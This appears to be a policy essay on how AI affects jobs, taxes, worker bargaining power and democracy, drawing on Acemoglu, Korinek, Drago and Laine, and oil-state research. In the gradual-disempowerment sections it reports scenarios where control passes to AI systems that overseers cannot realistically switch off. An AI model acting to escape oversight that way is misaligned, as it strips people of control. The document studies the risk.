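| 20.2% (2025, before the new law) | $50,526 | Worker |
| 30% (same as the worker) | $52,000 | Worker |

Under current law the employer saves about $1,400 a year by buying the software. It would save money even if the software got 2 percent less done than the worker.

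This can be bad for society. If the worker has no other job to go to and would do this one for anything above $35,000, having them do the task uses $35,000 worth of their time, while the software uses $48,400 worth of resources. The software therefore costs society $13,400 more, and the government loses nearly $15,000 in tax.

But the tax on software has less effect than one might expect from the gap between the rates. Raising it from 1.8 to 30 percent would add only 7 percent to the software's yearly cost, because most of that cost is loss of value, which companies can deduct. Cutting the tax on labor would have a larger effect. Lowering it from 30 to 20 percent would reduce the employer's cost to $43,750 if the worker still took home $35,000.

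Many companies also pay for AI by subscription or by use instead of buying it as an investment. They deduct these fees immediately, as they do wages, so the low tax rate on investment helps them only if it lets the AI company charge less.

### Whether the tax code really favors software

The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP, 2026) argues that the tax code favors machines over workers. It points out that a company can deduct a $500,000 machine at once but must deduct $500,000 of wages over ten years if it pays them over ten years. This is a weak example, because the company deducts each cost when it pays it. Muresianu, in *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel*, argues instead that companies could always deduct wages in full and that the 2025 law merely gave short-lived investments the same treatment.

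Muresianu is right about the company's own income tax, but wages are also subject to payroll taxes and the worker's income tax. Michel, in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, accepts that the employer's payroll tax is still a difference between labor and software, but says economists generally assume that workers bear it through lower pay. If workers bore the whole 30 percent tax in the example, abolishing it would raise the worker's take-home pay to $50,000 and leave the employer's cost unchanged, so the software would still be cheaper. Taxes on work cause extra automation only to the extent that they raise what employers pay, for instance because a minimum wage keeps pay from falling or because lower take-home pay leads some people to stop working.

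Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo think this effect is substantial. In their model, the best tax rates would be about 18 percent on labor and 27 percent on capital, and replacing the rates of the 2010s with these would raise employment by 4 percent. But people's overall gain would be worth only 0.38 percent of consumption, partly because those who took the new jobs would give up time they valued.

Watson, in *Increasing the Tax Burden on Capital Investment and Automation Hurts Workers*, cites research by Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman that found taxes on labor only slightly higher than taxes on capital in 2018. But that comparison uses average rates on all profits, including those from old investments. A company deciding whether to automate cares about the tax on its next investment, which the Congressional Research Service measures. The agency expects the 2025 tax cuts to raise business investment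 by only about 1.4 percent, so changes in these rates seem unlikely to redirect AI on their own.

A tax aimed at automation could be more efficient. In Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo's model, a 10 percent automation tax would stop companies from automating any task where a machine saves less than 10 percent. It would block the software in the example, which saves 3 percent. Employment would rise by 1.1 percent, and the economy would lose little because the blocked machines would have saved little.

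A tax office would struggle to tell software that replaces people from software that helps them. An article in The American Prospect proposes taxing tokens, the units of text AI companies charge for, to slow job losses and pay for a jobs program. Simon Johnson has called a tax on computing "a sensible policy lever" for slowing automation, according to the Cato Institute (2026), which opposes such taxes. But a token tax would apply equally to an AI that advises a cleaner and one that eliminates the cleaner's job. Brookings' *Future tax policy* warns that some tax reforms would be counterproductive until AI becomes far more autonomous.

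Critics and supporters of steering come closest to agreeing about training. Sharfuddin (2025), in *A Proactive Response to AI-Driven Job Displacement*, argues that the tax code makes it easier to invest in machines than in the people who must learn to use them. Muresianu also wants to let companies deduct more of their training costs. The Congressional Research Service estimates that training specific to one company already gets the same 1.8 percent rate as software, so the change would matter most for skills that people can use at other companies.

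### What developers choose to build

Acemoglu and colleagues think AI developers have their own reasons to favor automation. The leading companies already have engineers, sales teams and customers for products that automate office work. Helper tools might take sales from those products, and some would need years of development. Startups often hope to sell to the leading companies or be bought by one, so they build what those companies want.

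This explains why one company might hold back from building helper tools, but not why all of them would. Suppose a helper tool would bring in $8 million a year but take $5 million in sales from the developer's automation product. The developer would gain only $3 million, while a newcomer without an automation product would gain the full $8 million and should want to build the tool. Path dependence therefore keeps helper tools off the market only if something stops the newcomer. A dominant company might control the platform the tool has to run on, or rivals might copy the tool after the newcomer has paid for years of experiments.

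The evidence for this mechanism is mostly anecdotal. Acemoglu and colleagues concede that the market should correct much of the problem in time if helper tools are as profitable as they believe. Developers already sell chatbots and coding agents that people direct, which suggests that the market has some room for helper tools.

In his 2022 essay *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson puts more of the blame on the field's goal of building machines that match people, which goes back to Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to test whether a machine could pass for a person in conversation. Workers these machines can replace lose bargaining power and come to depend on whoever controls the machines. Brynjolfsson calls this a trap because people who have lost their economic power may also lack the political power to get out of it.

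He also argues that imitation limits what technology can achieve. If an inventor in ancient Greece had automated all the work of the time, such as herding sheep, making pots and mending carts, the Greeks would have had plenty of pots and free time but no modern medicine or air travel. Most of the improvement in living standards since then has come from doing things nobody could do before.

The field's goal can cause a market failure only if it shapes what developers build in ways that customer demand doesn't. There are signs of such a goal. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by comparing it with people, and METR rates models by the length of the tasks they can finish alone. But a good helper often needs the same abilities as a replacement. The imaginary AMT Assistant has to know much of what a senior mechanic knows before it can advise a junior one. Brynjolfsson wanted developers to adopt benchmarks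 for what people can do with machines that they couldn't do alone. Such benchmarks would take few resources to create, but their effect on products is hard to predict.

### When steering beats redistribution

Rents and taxes distort a company's decision only when the worker and the machine cost roughly the same. Replacing the forklift driver is wasteful if the machine costs between $20 and $30 an hour. If better AI lowers the cost to $5, replacing the driver is efficient however large the rent.

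Acemoglu and Johnson worry about "so-so" automation, which displaces workers but saves little, such as self-checkout machines that work badly. In *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?*, Gans doubts that much AI is like this. Companies have to reorganize their work to use AI, so he expects them to adopt it only where the gain is large. If he is right, or if AI keeps getting cheaper, supporters of steering will have to rely less on the argument that automation is wasteful and more on concerns about who receives the gains.

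Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argue in *Steering Technological Progress* that when redistribution is costly, a country can do better with a less productive technology that raises workers' wages directly. If a government could move money from winners to losers at no cost, it should let companies use the most productive technology and share the proceeds. But taxes discourage some work and investment, and benefits don't reach everyone they should. Korinek and Stiglitz find that steering technology is worth more the less efficient the safety net is.

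Suppose a country can adopt one of two technologies:

| | Owners gain | Workers gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation tool | $110 million | −$10 million | $100 million |
| Helper tool | $30 million | $50 million | $80 million |

With the automation tool, the government could tax owners $80 million and leave them with the same $30 million they would get from the helper. Workers would need to receive $60 million of that tax to end up with $50 million. Redistribution therefore matches or beats steering only if at least 75 cents of each tax dollar reaches workers.

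Korinek and Stiglitz also find that as technology reduces the value of labor, steering becomes more useful at first, then less useful after a certain point. Suppose the automation tool improves until owners gain $410 million. The government could then tax them $380 million, and workers would need to receive only $60 million of it, or 16 cents on the dollar. Even a very wasteful system of redistribution would be better than keeping the helper tool.

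So steering may be a good policy for a limited time. Acemoglu and colleagues doubt that AGI is close and want to build for several futures. That is sensible, but at the current pace of progress, a tool that takes a year to develop is a safer investment than one that takes five. The calculation also assumes that the government would collect the $380 million and pass enough of it on. Workers who doubt this have a reason to prefer the helper tool for longer.

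### Nine policies and a broader scheme

Acemoglu and colleagues propose nine policies, which the table groups by the problem each could address.

| Problem | Policies |
|---|---|
| Workers lack bargaining power | Give workers a say in how employers use AI; protect people's expertise from unpaid use as training data |
| Taxes favor software | Tax hiring, training, equipment and software equally |
| Dominant developers favor automation | Enforce antitrust law; hold prize competitions |
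| Researchers aim to match people | Fund research on AI that works with people |
| Helper tools lack customers | Support them in health care and education; build AI expertise in government |
| Rules keep people from using new abilities | Loosen occupational licensing |

Governments probably have the most influence through their spending on health care and education. Government insurance programs paid for 43 percent of the $4.9 trillion that Americans spent on health care in 2023, and governments supply 92 percent of school funding. Medicare, the public insurance program for older people, could set payments for care that nurse practitioners provide using AI.

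Less money goes to research grants. The federal government spent close to $3 billion a year on AI research between 2022 and 2024. Industry hired nearly 70 percent of new US PhDs in AI in 2020, up from 21 percent in 2004. Grants could still support work that companies neglect, such as studying which designs help people learn.

The proposal on expertise addresses a different missing price, the one companies would pay to train AI on their employees' work. Few people would willingly train their own replacement, but companies can use that work without asking. If the workers whose chats trained the support assistant in Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's study could charge for that use, they would share in the earnings from the assistant.

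Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026), a June report on AI and work, sorts policies into four types:

- Brakes slow the automation of jobs to buy time, without discouraging the use of AI in general.
- Steers encourage employers to use AI in ways that improve work, and encourage workers to enter less vulnerable occupations such as skilled nursing.
- Buffers, such as unemployment insurance and retraining, reduce the harm to people who lose work.
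- Shifts change the role of paid work itself, through a shorter working week or public stakes in AI wealth, for example.

Policies that slow automation and policies that steer it can both save jobs, but only those that steer it are meant to make people more capable. For example, a law that requires a human teacher in every classroom keeps teachers employed whether or not their software is any good.

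### Whether officials can choose well

Gans objects that the nine policies aren't justified by a market failure. Governments regulate fossil fuels because people who burn them don't pay for the pollution, and he can't find an equally clear market failure behind each proposal. He thinks the list is mostly things that Acemoglu and colleagues would like to see anyway.

This is fair to several of the policies. Governments would benefit from AI expertise, and looser licensing would be worth considering, even if companies had no bias toward automation. The tax and antitrust proposals do match causes the paper names. But rents are the cause with the best evidence, and none of the nine policies makes an employer pay for the income a displaced worker loses.

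The United States already has a weak charge of that kind. Employers who lay off more people pay higher unemployment insurance taxes. Muresianu wants to reduce or end this practice because it also makes employers wary of hiring. A charge on layoffs would miss much of the effect AI seems to be having on jobs, since companies have mostly responded to AI by hiring less.

*The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), a post from the American Enterprise Institute, argues that officials can't foresee which tools will help workers. Cash machines seemed likely to eliminate bank tellers, but they made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and moved tellers into customer service. Spreadsheets created careers in financial analysis, and GPS helped launch ride-hailing and delivery apps.

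These examples show how hard prediction is, but not all of them turned out well for workers. Drivers' relative earnings fell as ride-hailing spread, and the number of bank tellers eventually declined as customers moved to banking by phone.

Policies also differ in how much foresight they require. Taxing workers and software equally doesn't require anyone to guess which tools will succeed, but giving a grant to a particular tool does. Public school officials can't avoid choosing, because they have to buy one product or another. They could first run trials and measure the effects on pupils and teachers, which would take time but require less guessing.

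### Competition between companies and countries

Businesses often say they have to automate to stay competitive. If replacing workers cuts a company's costs by 10 percent, a rival that keeps its workers may lose customers. A single company can therefore do little to steer AI away from automation that really is cheaper. A rule that covers the whole industry removes this problem, as long as customers can't easily buy from companies the rule doesn't cover.

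Acemoglu and Johnson reply that employers have made different choices in countries where workers have more power, and that those countries still have globally competitive companies. Gans, who disagrees with them about much else, finds this a compelling case against the idea that automation is inevitable. But the evidence shows that countries had some choice with earlier technologies, and AI may leave them less choice if it cuts costs by much more.

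Muresianu warns that countries fall behind when they adopt technology slowly. He cites Federal Reserve research that attributes part of the gap between European and American incomes since 2000 to Europe's lower investment in new technology. A US Senate bill introduced in July 2026 would stop companies from immediately deducting the full cost of data center investments, and the Tax Foundation says this may drive AI investment abroad.

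This objection is stronger against policies that slow the adoption of technology than against policies that redirect it, because a hospital that adopts a good diagnostic assistant is not adopting technology slowly. The objection's strength also depends on the industry. A bank can move its call center to another country or buy the service from an AI company there, but patients and pupils mostly need care and teaching where they live. That is another reason to try redirecting technology first in health care and education.

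### What happened when people tried

Hollywood's screenwriters won the best-known agreement on AI after a strike of nearly five months in 2023. The studios agreed not to count AI as a writer, not to require writers to use it, and to tell writers when material came from AI. Writers could still use AI if the studio consented. The contract covered all the major studios, so none could undercut the others by ignoring it.

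The contract gave writers some control over AI but no guarantee of work, since settling who writes a show doesn't make a studio order one. The Writers Guild of America West counted 42 percent fewer television writing jobs in the 2023–24 season than in the season before. AI probably wasn't the main cause, because the strike took up part of that season and studios were ordering fewer series.

Few workers could copy the writers' approach. Brookings notes that just under 6 percent of US private-sector workers belong to unions, and that people in the jobs most exposed to AI are the least likely to belong to one.

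German employees can elect a works council, which represents them within a company whether or not they belong to a union. An employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technology that can monitor staff, and since 2021 the council has had a right to an outside expert when it assesses AI. There is little evidence on how works councils affect companies' use of AI, but there is some from industrial robots. In *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues found that robots did not make German factory workers more likely to lose their jobs between 1994 and 2014. Many moved to different work for the same employer, and factories reduced their workforces by hiring fewer young people.

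Works councils may have protected existing staff. But US payroll records show a similar pattern in jobs exposed to AI, where few workers have a union and almost none have a council. The reason may instead be that employers find it easier to stop hiring than to fire people. Either way, giving current employees a say does little for someone looking for a first job.

US states have mostly tried to restrict automation. In 2025 Illinois banned the use of AI in place of community college teachers and mental health professionals. California passed a law in 2024 that requires human judgment in certain sensitive decisions, and several other states have followed. Brookings points out that relatively few people have ever made decisions such as who gets parole or public benefits, so these rules protect the public more than they protect employment. In New York, lawmakers have proposed taxing companies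 that replace workers or denying them subsidies, and the governor has set up a commission on AI and work. There is no good evidence yet on how any of these measures affect jobs or pay.

The clearest evidence that governments can change which technology an industry uses predates the AI boom. A 2009 federal law offered US hospitals money for adopting electronic health records and penalized those that didn't. About 10 percent of hospitals had such records at the time, and nearly all did within a decade.

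Doctors did not always benefit. *Allocation of Physician Time in Ambulatory Practice*, an observational study of 57 American physicians by Christine Sinsky and colleagues, found that they spent nearly two hours on records and desk work for every hour with patients. Electronic records weren't responsible for all of this, since paper records took time too. But the government had paid hospitals to adopt and use electronic records, not to give doctors more time with patients. A government that wants AI to help nurses and teachers would have to measure whether it does, and base its payments on the results.

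## Why control over work and decisions might matter beyond income

Doctors who complain about electronic records usually aren't complaining about their pay. They want more say over how they spend the day, which is one of three things people can mean by human agency:

- say over one's own work, such as how to do it and in what order
- bargaining power that comes from being needed, because an employer or government would lose something if people stopped cooperating
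- collective control of institutions, through elections, courts and unions

People can have control over their work, bargaining power, or a say in politics without having the other two. A novelist with no readers decides everything about her work but has no leverage over publishers. A warehouse worker in a labor shortage follows a scanner's instructions all day but can win a raise by threatening to leave. A retired person has no job to threaten to quit but can still vote.

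Bargaining power often helps people get the other two. *Labor, Capital, and Machine* (2026) summarizes labor process theory, which studies how employers turn the hours they pay for into work. According to the theory, managers need both control over workers and workers' initiative, so they have a reason to give workers some freedom. If AI supplied the initiative, managers would have less reason to do so. Verfassungsblog (2025) describes a similar bargain on a larger scale, in which North American and European workers accepted their bosses' authority but won the right to form unions and strike.

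### Two countries with the same income

Imagine two countries, Arvia and Belmar, where everyone lives on $50,000 a year and prices are the same. Arvians earn the money by working. In Belmar, machines do all the work, including policing and tax collection, and the government pays everyone $50,000. Belmarans have far more free time, and many may be happier.

Then both governments decide to halve everyone's income. Arvia's truck drivers strike, and the shops run out of food. Its tax officials refuse to process the change, and its police let the protesters through. Borretti's *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* describes this power to stop cooperating as a kind of veto. Belmarans can march too, but the trucks keep running and the machines clear the streets.

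So part of what Belmar lacks is a secure income. If each year brings a 2 percent chance that its government will end the payments for good, they have only about a 55 percent chance of lasting 30 years. Although the two incomes are equal today, a careful person would pay to swap Belmar's for Arvia's.

Suppose instead that Belmar's rulers are so kind that they would never cut the payments. The philosopher Philip Pettit would still object. As *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) summarizes his view, people are unfree whenever someone can interfere with them arbitrarily, even if nobody does. The economist Amartya Sen judges welfare by the lives a person can actually choose. By that standard, Belmar's people do well in some ways, since they can spend the day as they like. But they can't choose a life in which others rely on their work, or change how their country is run.

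Many people who live on money they don't work for are protected by people whose work is needed. Judges and police officers protect a rich heir's property, and pensioners vote alongside their working children. This may be why few of them seem to feel oppressed. In Belmar, nobody's work is needed, so nobody can protect anyone else in this way.

Belmar's people would be missing much less if they could vote the government out and be sure the machines would obey the result. Being needed seems to matter mostly because it helps people keep that kind of control.

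### From being unneeded to being ignored

Two works from 2025 argue that real countries could end up like Belmar. One is *The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine. The other is by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Their arguments differ in places but share five premises:

1. Governments and companies treat ordinary people well partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials.
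2. AI will come to do most of this work better or more cheaply.
3. Competition will push companies and governments to use it, including those that would rather keep people.
4. Once the powerful no longer need people, they will have less reason to invest in them or give in to their demands.
5. Votes, laws and protests won't make up for this, because AI will weaken them too.

The first premise fits much of history. Governments that depend on income tax gain when citizens are educated and healthy, and Drago and Laine point out that technology companies have done employees' laundry to keep them from leaving. But *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution*, a post on the forum LessWrong that is sympathetic to the argument, acknowledges that no single theory of what caused democracy is accepted. Rich countries also spend heavily on pensioners, who do little paid work, so people can have political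 influence even when their work isn't needed.

The second premise is a forecast, and it requires much more than AI that can do most office work. Drago and Laine expect robots to take longer, so drivers and electricians would still have bargaining power after programmers had lost theirs. Competition puts the most pressure on armies and on companies whose customers can easily go elsewhere.

To illustrate the fourth premise, suppose a government collects $100 billion a year, $80 billion of it from workers. A general strike that stops their payments for a month costs the government about $6.7 billion. If the strikers want hospitals that cost $3 billion, the government saves money by giving in. Now suppose AI companies pay $80 billion and workers pay only $20 billion. The same strike costs about $1.7 billion, which is less than the hospitals, so the government saves money by waiting for the strike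 to end.

Elections could still force the government to build the hospitals, so the argument depends on its fifth premise. Kulveit and colleagues note that machines that work as intended will not refuse orders, as soldiers and police officers can. Companies that profit from automation can also spend their profits on lobbying and advertising. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) concludes that large-scale automation of labor and the inequality it could bring threaten democracies most, and that automated armies and cheaper repression add to the danger.

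The two works disagree about who would end up in charge. Drago and Laine worry mainly about power going to the people who own or govern the machines. Kulveit and colleagues think it could pass to AI systems themselves, without any plot, as people hand over one decision after another. This could happen even if people kept their jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) raises the possibility that teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone while producing work that doesn't reflect human values. People would then have less influence over what their work was for.

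Kulveit and colleagues also explain why redistribution may not solve the problem. If people live on government payments, they depend more on the government while it depends less on them, so economic leverage shifts from citizens to the state.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming that technology advances without interruption, as if society had no influence on it. The criticism is fair, because people would lose their leverage over years and could use what remained to win stronger protections. Kulveit and colleagues argue, however, that the economy, the state and culture influence one another, so losing influence over one makes it harder to keep influence over the others. Their argument explains how people could fail to respond in time, but it doesn't show that they will.

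### Countries that live on oil

The closest real cases are rentier states, which live on income from oil or other resources instead of taxing their citizens. In 2022, company taxes supplied 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Drago and Laine put oil's share at about 30 percent in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. They would see a warning sign if taxes on AI companies came to supply similar shares of other countries' revenue.

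*What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2015) reviewed hundreds of studies and found strong evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. Between 1960 and 2008, no authoritarian country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico became a democracy. The evidence on existing democracies is mixed, and some studies find that oil makes them more stable.

The effect appeared only after the 1970s, when most oil-exporting governments took over their oil industries and began collecting profits that used to go to foreign companies. So the effect seems to depend on who receives the money, not just on whether a country has oil. This makes the comparison with AI less exact, because AI profits go first to private companies, most of them in a few countries. Governments elsewhere could lose taxpayers without gaining a windfall.

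*Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) tested the theory in reverse by studying 36 countries whose oil production had peaked and then declined for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. Many countries became more democratic in this period anyway, but even compared with the general trend among these oil producers, their democracy scores were about 9 points higher on a 100-point scale after 15 years. Government revenue fell, protests increased and elections became more competitive, as one would expect if rulers could no longer ignore their citizens. Something else that happened around the same time in each country could explain these changes, but the researchers think this is unlikely.

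Norway is the best-known exception. Its oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person, and it remains one of the world's strongest democracies. It was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil. *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* similarly found that, across 12 countries, oil usually harmed democracy in the long run, but not where democracy was already strong. Masi et al. (2024) report that resource income also weakened governments' ability to raise taxes, except where institutions limited executive power.

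This is encouraging for established democracies. But Norway still gets about 70 percent of its revenue from other sources, and most Norwegian adults work. Its example shows that a democracy can handle a windfall, which is easier than staying democratic when nobody's work is needed.

Oman is an exception of a different kind. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog 2023) compares it with Equatorial Guinea, which had about the same resource income per person, slightly above $8,000 a year. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that Oman's rulers spent oil money on public services to win people over because an organized movement wanted to overthrow them. Across many countries, secondary school enrollment was 15 percentage points higher in oil states that had faced such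 a threat than in those that had not.

So people can get a lot from a ruler who fears them, even if the ruler doesn't need their taxes. Drago and Laine reply that AI surveillance and armed drones could remove that fear, and that rulers could then take back what they granted under threat. Omanis also got their schools and clinics from an autocrat. Like Belmarans, they gained a better standard of living but not control of the government.

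Other researchers think oil gets too much of the blame. *Ballots over Barrels* (Swenson and Schmoll, 2026) examines Guyana, where ExxonMobil found huge oil deposits in 2015. The ruling party delayed an election and then refused for five months to accept defeat. Swenson and Schmoll trace this crisis, which resembled the resource curse, to ethnic divisions and a winner-take-all electoral system. It began before Guyana was producing much oil. But Guyana has received oil money for only a few years, so the effects could still appear.

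Oil states also still need people to run the ministries and the army. If autocrats are harder to remove when they don't need taxpayers, they should be even harder to remove when they don't need soldiers either. No government has been in that position, so the evidence from oil states can't show how well a democracy like Norway's would withstand it.

### What workers say they want

These arguments concern power over governments, but workers who worry about AI mostly have more immediate concerns. Shao and colleagues found that US workers usually wanted more involvement in their tasks than experts thought necessary. But when asked to describe aloud how they imagined using AI, only 28 percent of the workers expressed fear or other negative feelings. Of these, 45 percent didn't trust AI to be accurate or reliable, 23 percent feared losing their job, and 16 percent (about 5 percent of all the workers)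 talked about its lack of human qualities, a category that included wanting to keep creative control and make their own decisions. Agency doesn't seem to be most people's first concern, although they may care about it when asked.

Shao and colleagues also used a language model to match startups backed by the investor Y Combinator to the tasks they might automate. About 41 percent of the matches involved tasks that workers had little desire to automate. The matches were spread fairly evenly between wanted and unwanted tasks, so the startups seem to choose tasks without much regard for what workers want.

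*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI, with 45 examples from work and everyday life. People were more willing to automate a task if they trusted the AI or expected to save money, and less willing if they thought they would lose a source of fulfillment. When answering in their own words, they often said they wanted AI to do much of the work while a person supervised it or had the final say. The sample is small, but the results suggest that many people care more about making the decisions than about doing the work themselves.

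Workers in other countries have also been fairly positive about AI. In early 2022, before ChatGPT was released, the OECD surveyed 5,334 workers in finance and manufacturing in seven countries, including Germany, France and Canada. In *The Impact of AI on the Workplace* (2023), Lane, Williams and Broecke report that about four in five of those who used AI said it had improved their performance, and about three in five said they enjoyed their work more. Workers reported better results where employers had trained or consulted their staff. Employers who consult staff may also treat them better in other ways, so this doesn't prove that consultation caused the better results.

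### Working under software

*From Tool to Agent* (2026) points out that surveys of this kind ask workers what they want AI to do, while many people already work under software their employer chose. It can assign their tasks, time their breaks and score their calls.

Such software is common. The OECD surveyed more than 6,000 managers in six countries for *Algorithmic Management in the Workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025). About 90 percent of the US companies used at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with 79 percent in the four European countries and 40 percent in Japan. Many of these tools are simple programs that don't use AI. Even so, 28 percent of managers worried that it was unclear who was accountable for the tools' decisions, and 27 percent worried that they couldn't easily follow the reasoning behind those decisions.

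Employers usually justify monitoring by saying that it makes people work better. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Work Outcomes* (Ravid et al., 2022) combined 94 samples with more than 23,000 people and found no evidence that monitoring improved performance, but found that it increased stress. Workers had better attitudes when the monitoring was less invasive and employers were open about it. Most of these studies are older than today's AI, which can judge what a person says instead of just counting keystrokes.

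People may resent being monitored by AI more than being monitored by a person. *Algorithmic Versus Human Surveillance Leads to Lower Perceptions of Autonomy and Increased Resistance* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) reports four experiments with about 1,200 people. In two of them, participants came up with ideas while either a person or an algorithm supposedly watched. Those who thought an algorithm was watching complained more and performed worse. In another experiment, people who imagined working in a call center objected less to an algorithm meant to help them improve than to one meant to grade them. Short experiments can't show how people feel after a year, but these suggest that employers themselves may not benefit from taking away workers' say over their work.

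### Who is responsible when software decides

A worker whose app cuts her hours may hear that "the system" did it. In *AI is not an agent*, an essay for the Oxford Internet Institute, Margaryan (2025) argues that this wording misdescribes who is responsible. She distinguishes between treating AI as a competitor, a collaborator and a tool. She says agency passes to those who design and control the machines, not to the machines themselves, as people who describe AI as a competitor claim. She also rejects the idea of AI as a collaborator, because collaborators must be capable of intention and moral responsibility. She thinks AI should remain a tool, with people firmly in control.

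This is a useful correction for the worker's app, since a manager chose to buy it and could switch it off. But people can still be responsible for what an AI does if we call it an agent. A company is usually responsible for what its employees do at work, and they are agents in every sense. Calling AI a tool also doesn't guarantee that anyone controls it. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, managers could remain responsible on paper for systems that they don't understand and can't realistically switch off.

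### Dull jobs and free time

Some critics think this concern for agency romanticizes work. Many people spend 40 hours a week following orders in jobs they would leave if they could afford to. With a secure income, they could raise children, make music or run a local club, and would decide more for themselves than they could at work.

The critics are largely right about people's say over their own work. Someone who packs boxes by following instructions on a scanner would gain if the job were automated and they kept their full pay. But even people with no freedom in their jobs have bargaining power if others need their work, and they would lose it if their jobs were automated. Bus drivers can't choose their routes, but they can disrupt a city within an hour by striking. A shorter working week could give people much of the same free time while preserving that power. Drivers who worked 30 hours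 a week instead of 40 would have ten more hours to themselves and could still disrupt the city by striking.

### Whether competition leaves a choice

Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil founded Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work. In their 2025 essay *The Future of AI Is Already Written*, they argue that people discover technologies more than they choose them. Inventors have often arrived at the same idea independently, and societies with no contact developed similar tools. Barnett and colleagues expect AI that only assists people to lose out to AI that does the whole job, because companies and countries that automate fully will outcompete those that don't. In their view, the only choice is whether to help bring about full automation or wait for others to do it.

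Mechanize makes money by helping AI developers train models to do jobs, so its founders have an interest in this conclusion. In *Extinction-level capitalism*, Butterick cites political theorist Langdon Winner's warning that once a technology is entrenched, people dismiss those who object to it as dreamers. Neither point shows that Barnett and colleagues are wrong. Countries have kept human cloning from becoming an industry, but cloning would earn very little, so it is a poor precedent for AI.

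Drago and Laine accept that competition is powerful, but they argue that its outcome depends on which technologies exist. Bronze weapons were so scarce that a small elite of charioteers could dominate the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm whole armies, and power spread to more people. Building technologies that make ordinary people more useful could therefore change what succeeds under competition.

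This works only as long as people with tools can compete with full automation. If machines alone become much cheaper, better tools won't save most jobs, and only rules that bind all competitors could. Lazar and Pascal ask whether democracies should even allow companies to pursue AGI. One country would find it hard to stop them alone, but several acting together might at least delay full automation. The delay would help if people used it to secure rights they would later be too weak to demand.

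### When the person adds nothing

For some years after computers beat the best chess players, a person with a computer could still beat a computer alone, but now the person rarely helps. The same could happen in medicine or engineering, and earlier experiments found that people working with AI often did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. A company that kept a person involved would then pay more and get worse results.

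People should accept having less control over many decisions. If AI can design safer bridges on its own, nobody should have to drive over a worse one so that an engineer can feel useful. But the people who live there should decide whether to build the bridge and whose houses to demolish for it, just as a patient decides whether to have an operation. *To Make Sure AI Advances Democracy, First Ask, ‘Who Does It Serve?’* (Reisman, 2025) argues that democracy gets its legitimacy from how people decide rather than what they decide.

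This reply is a much stronger defense of collective control than of jobs. A town that votes on a bridge loses little to its neighbors, but an engineering firm that pays engineers it doesn't need will lose its clients.

### Tools for everyone, including the powerful

Tools that make everyone more capable also help people who want to do harm. Suppose one American in a million, or about 340 people, would release an engineered disease if they could. If only one person in 10,000 has the skill, and it is no more common among those 340, the chance that any of them has it is about 3 percent. A tool that gave everyone the skill would give it to all 340.

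The usual reply is that developers can withhold a few dangerous abilities and leave people the rest. An AI can help someone with a lease or a tax return without being able to help anyone make a virus. Drago and Laine also want more work on technologies that guard against catastrophes. These measures are sensible, but they fall short of the ideal of giving everyone powerful AI to use as they wish. They also give a lot of power to whoever decides which abilities are too dangerous.

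People who are already powerful may gain the most from AI even if nobody misuses it. Cheap legal advice may help a tenant more than a landlord who already has lawyers, but political influence depends on having more resources than one's opponents. If the landlords' association spends $2 million on using AI to write to every legislator and test its arguments, tenants may lose influence over housing law even though they get better legal advice.

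Reisman proposes giving people personal AI agents that are loyal to them and work with any company's systems, so that users can leave a company that treats them badly. This would help the tenant make sure that the advice serves her and not the company selling it. It would do much less about the $2 million, because loyalty doesn't give an agent more money to spend. Limits on political spending and stronger antitrust laws would address that more directly, and they will be easier for tenants to win while politicians still need tenants' work and taxes.

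## Whether income and ownership could be shared if most work were automated

People who own machines can live on the income from them, even if no one needs their labor. The plan to automate first and share the proceeds would extend this arrangement to everyone.

The plan's biggest advantage is how many people it reaches. The United States has about 340 million people and roughly 160 million jobs, so more than half of Americans depend on savings, taxes or somebody else's pay. Better tools for workers do little for a child, a retired farmer or a woman who looks after her disabled brother, but a payment to everyone would help all three. Nobody would need a dull job to have an income, and patients wouldn't have to accept a less accurate diagnosis to keep a doctor employed.

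Making up workers' lost income might not cost much. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), the economist Anton Korinek suggests giving workers "a small sliver" of the fast-growing output that AGI would produce. Suppose workers receive $60 of an economy's $100 output, and AI then raises output to $300 but cuts their total pay to $40. Restoring their income would take $20, or less than 7 percent of the new output.

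If output rose only to $110, the same $20 would be twice the gain. The plan therefore works only if AI makes the economy much richer and someone is able and willing to collect the money.

### What human work would be worth

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025), who developed the task model with Acemoglu, works out what could happen to pay in the long run. His two main assumptions are that people eventually learn how to do every kind of work with computers, given enough computing power (compute), and that the supply of compute keeps growing without limit. For physical work, he counts energy as part of compute and assumes that computers can control whatever machines they need.

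He divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. An economy can't keep growing without more bottleneck work, such as producing energy, delivering goods and doing science, unless the price of that work rises without limit. It can keep growing without more supplementary work, which he suggests may include crafts, hospitality and the work of judges.

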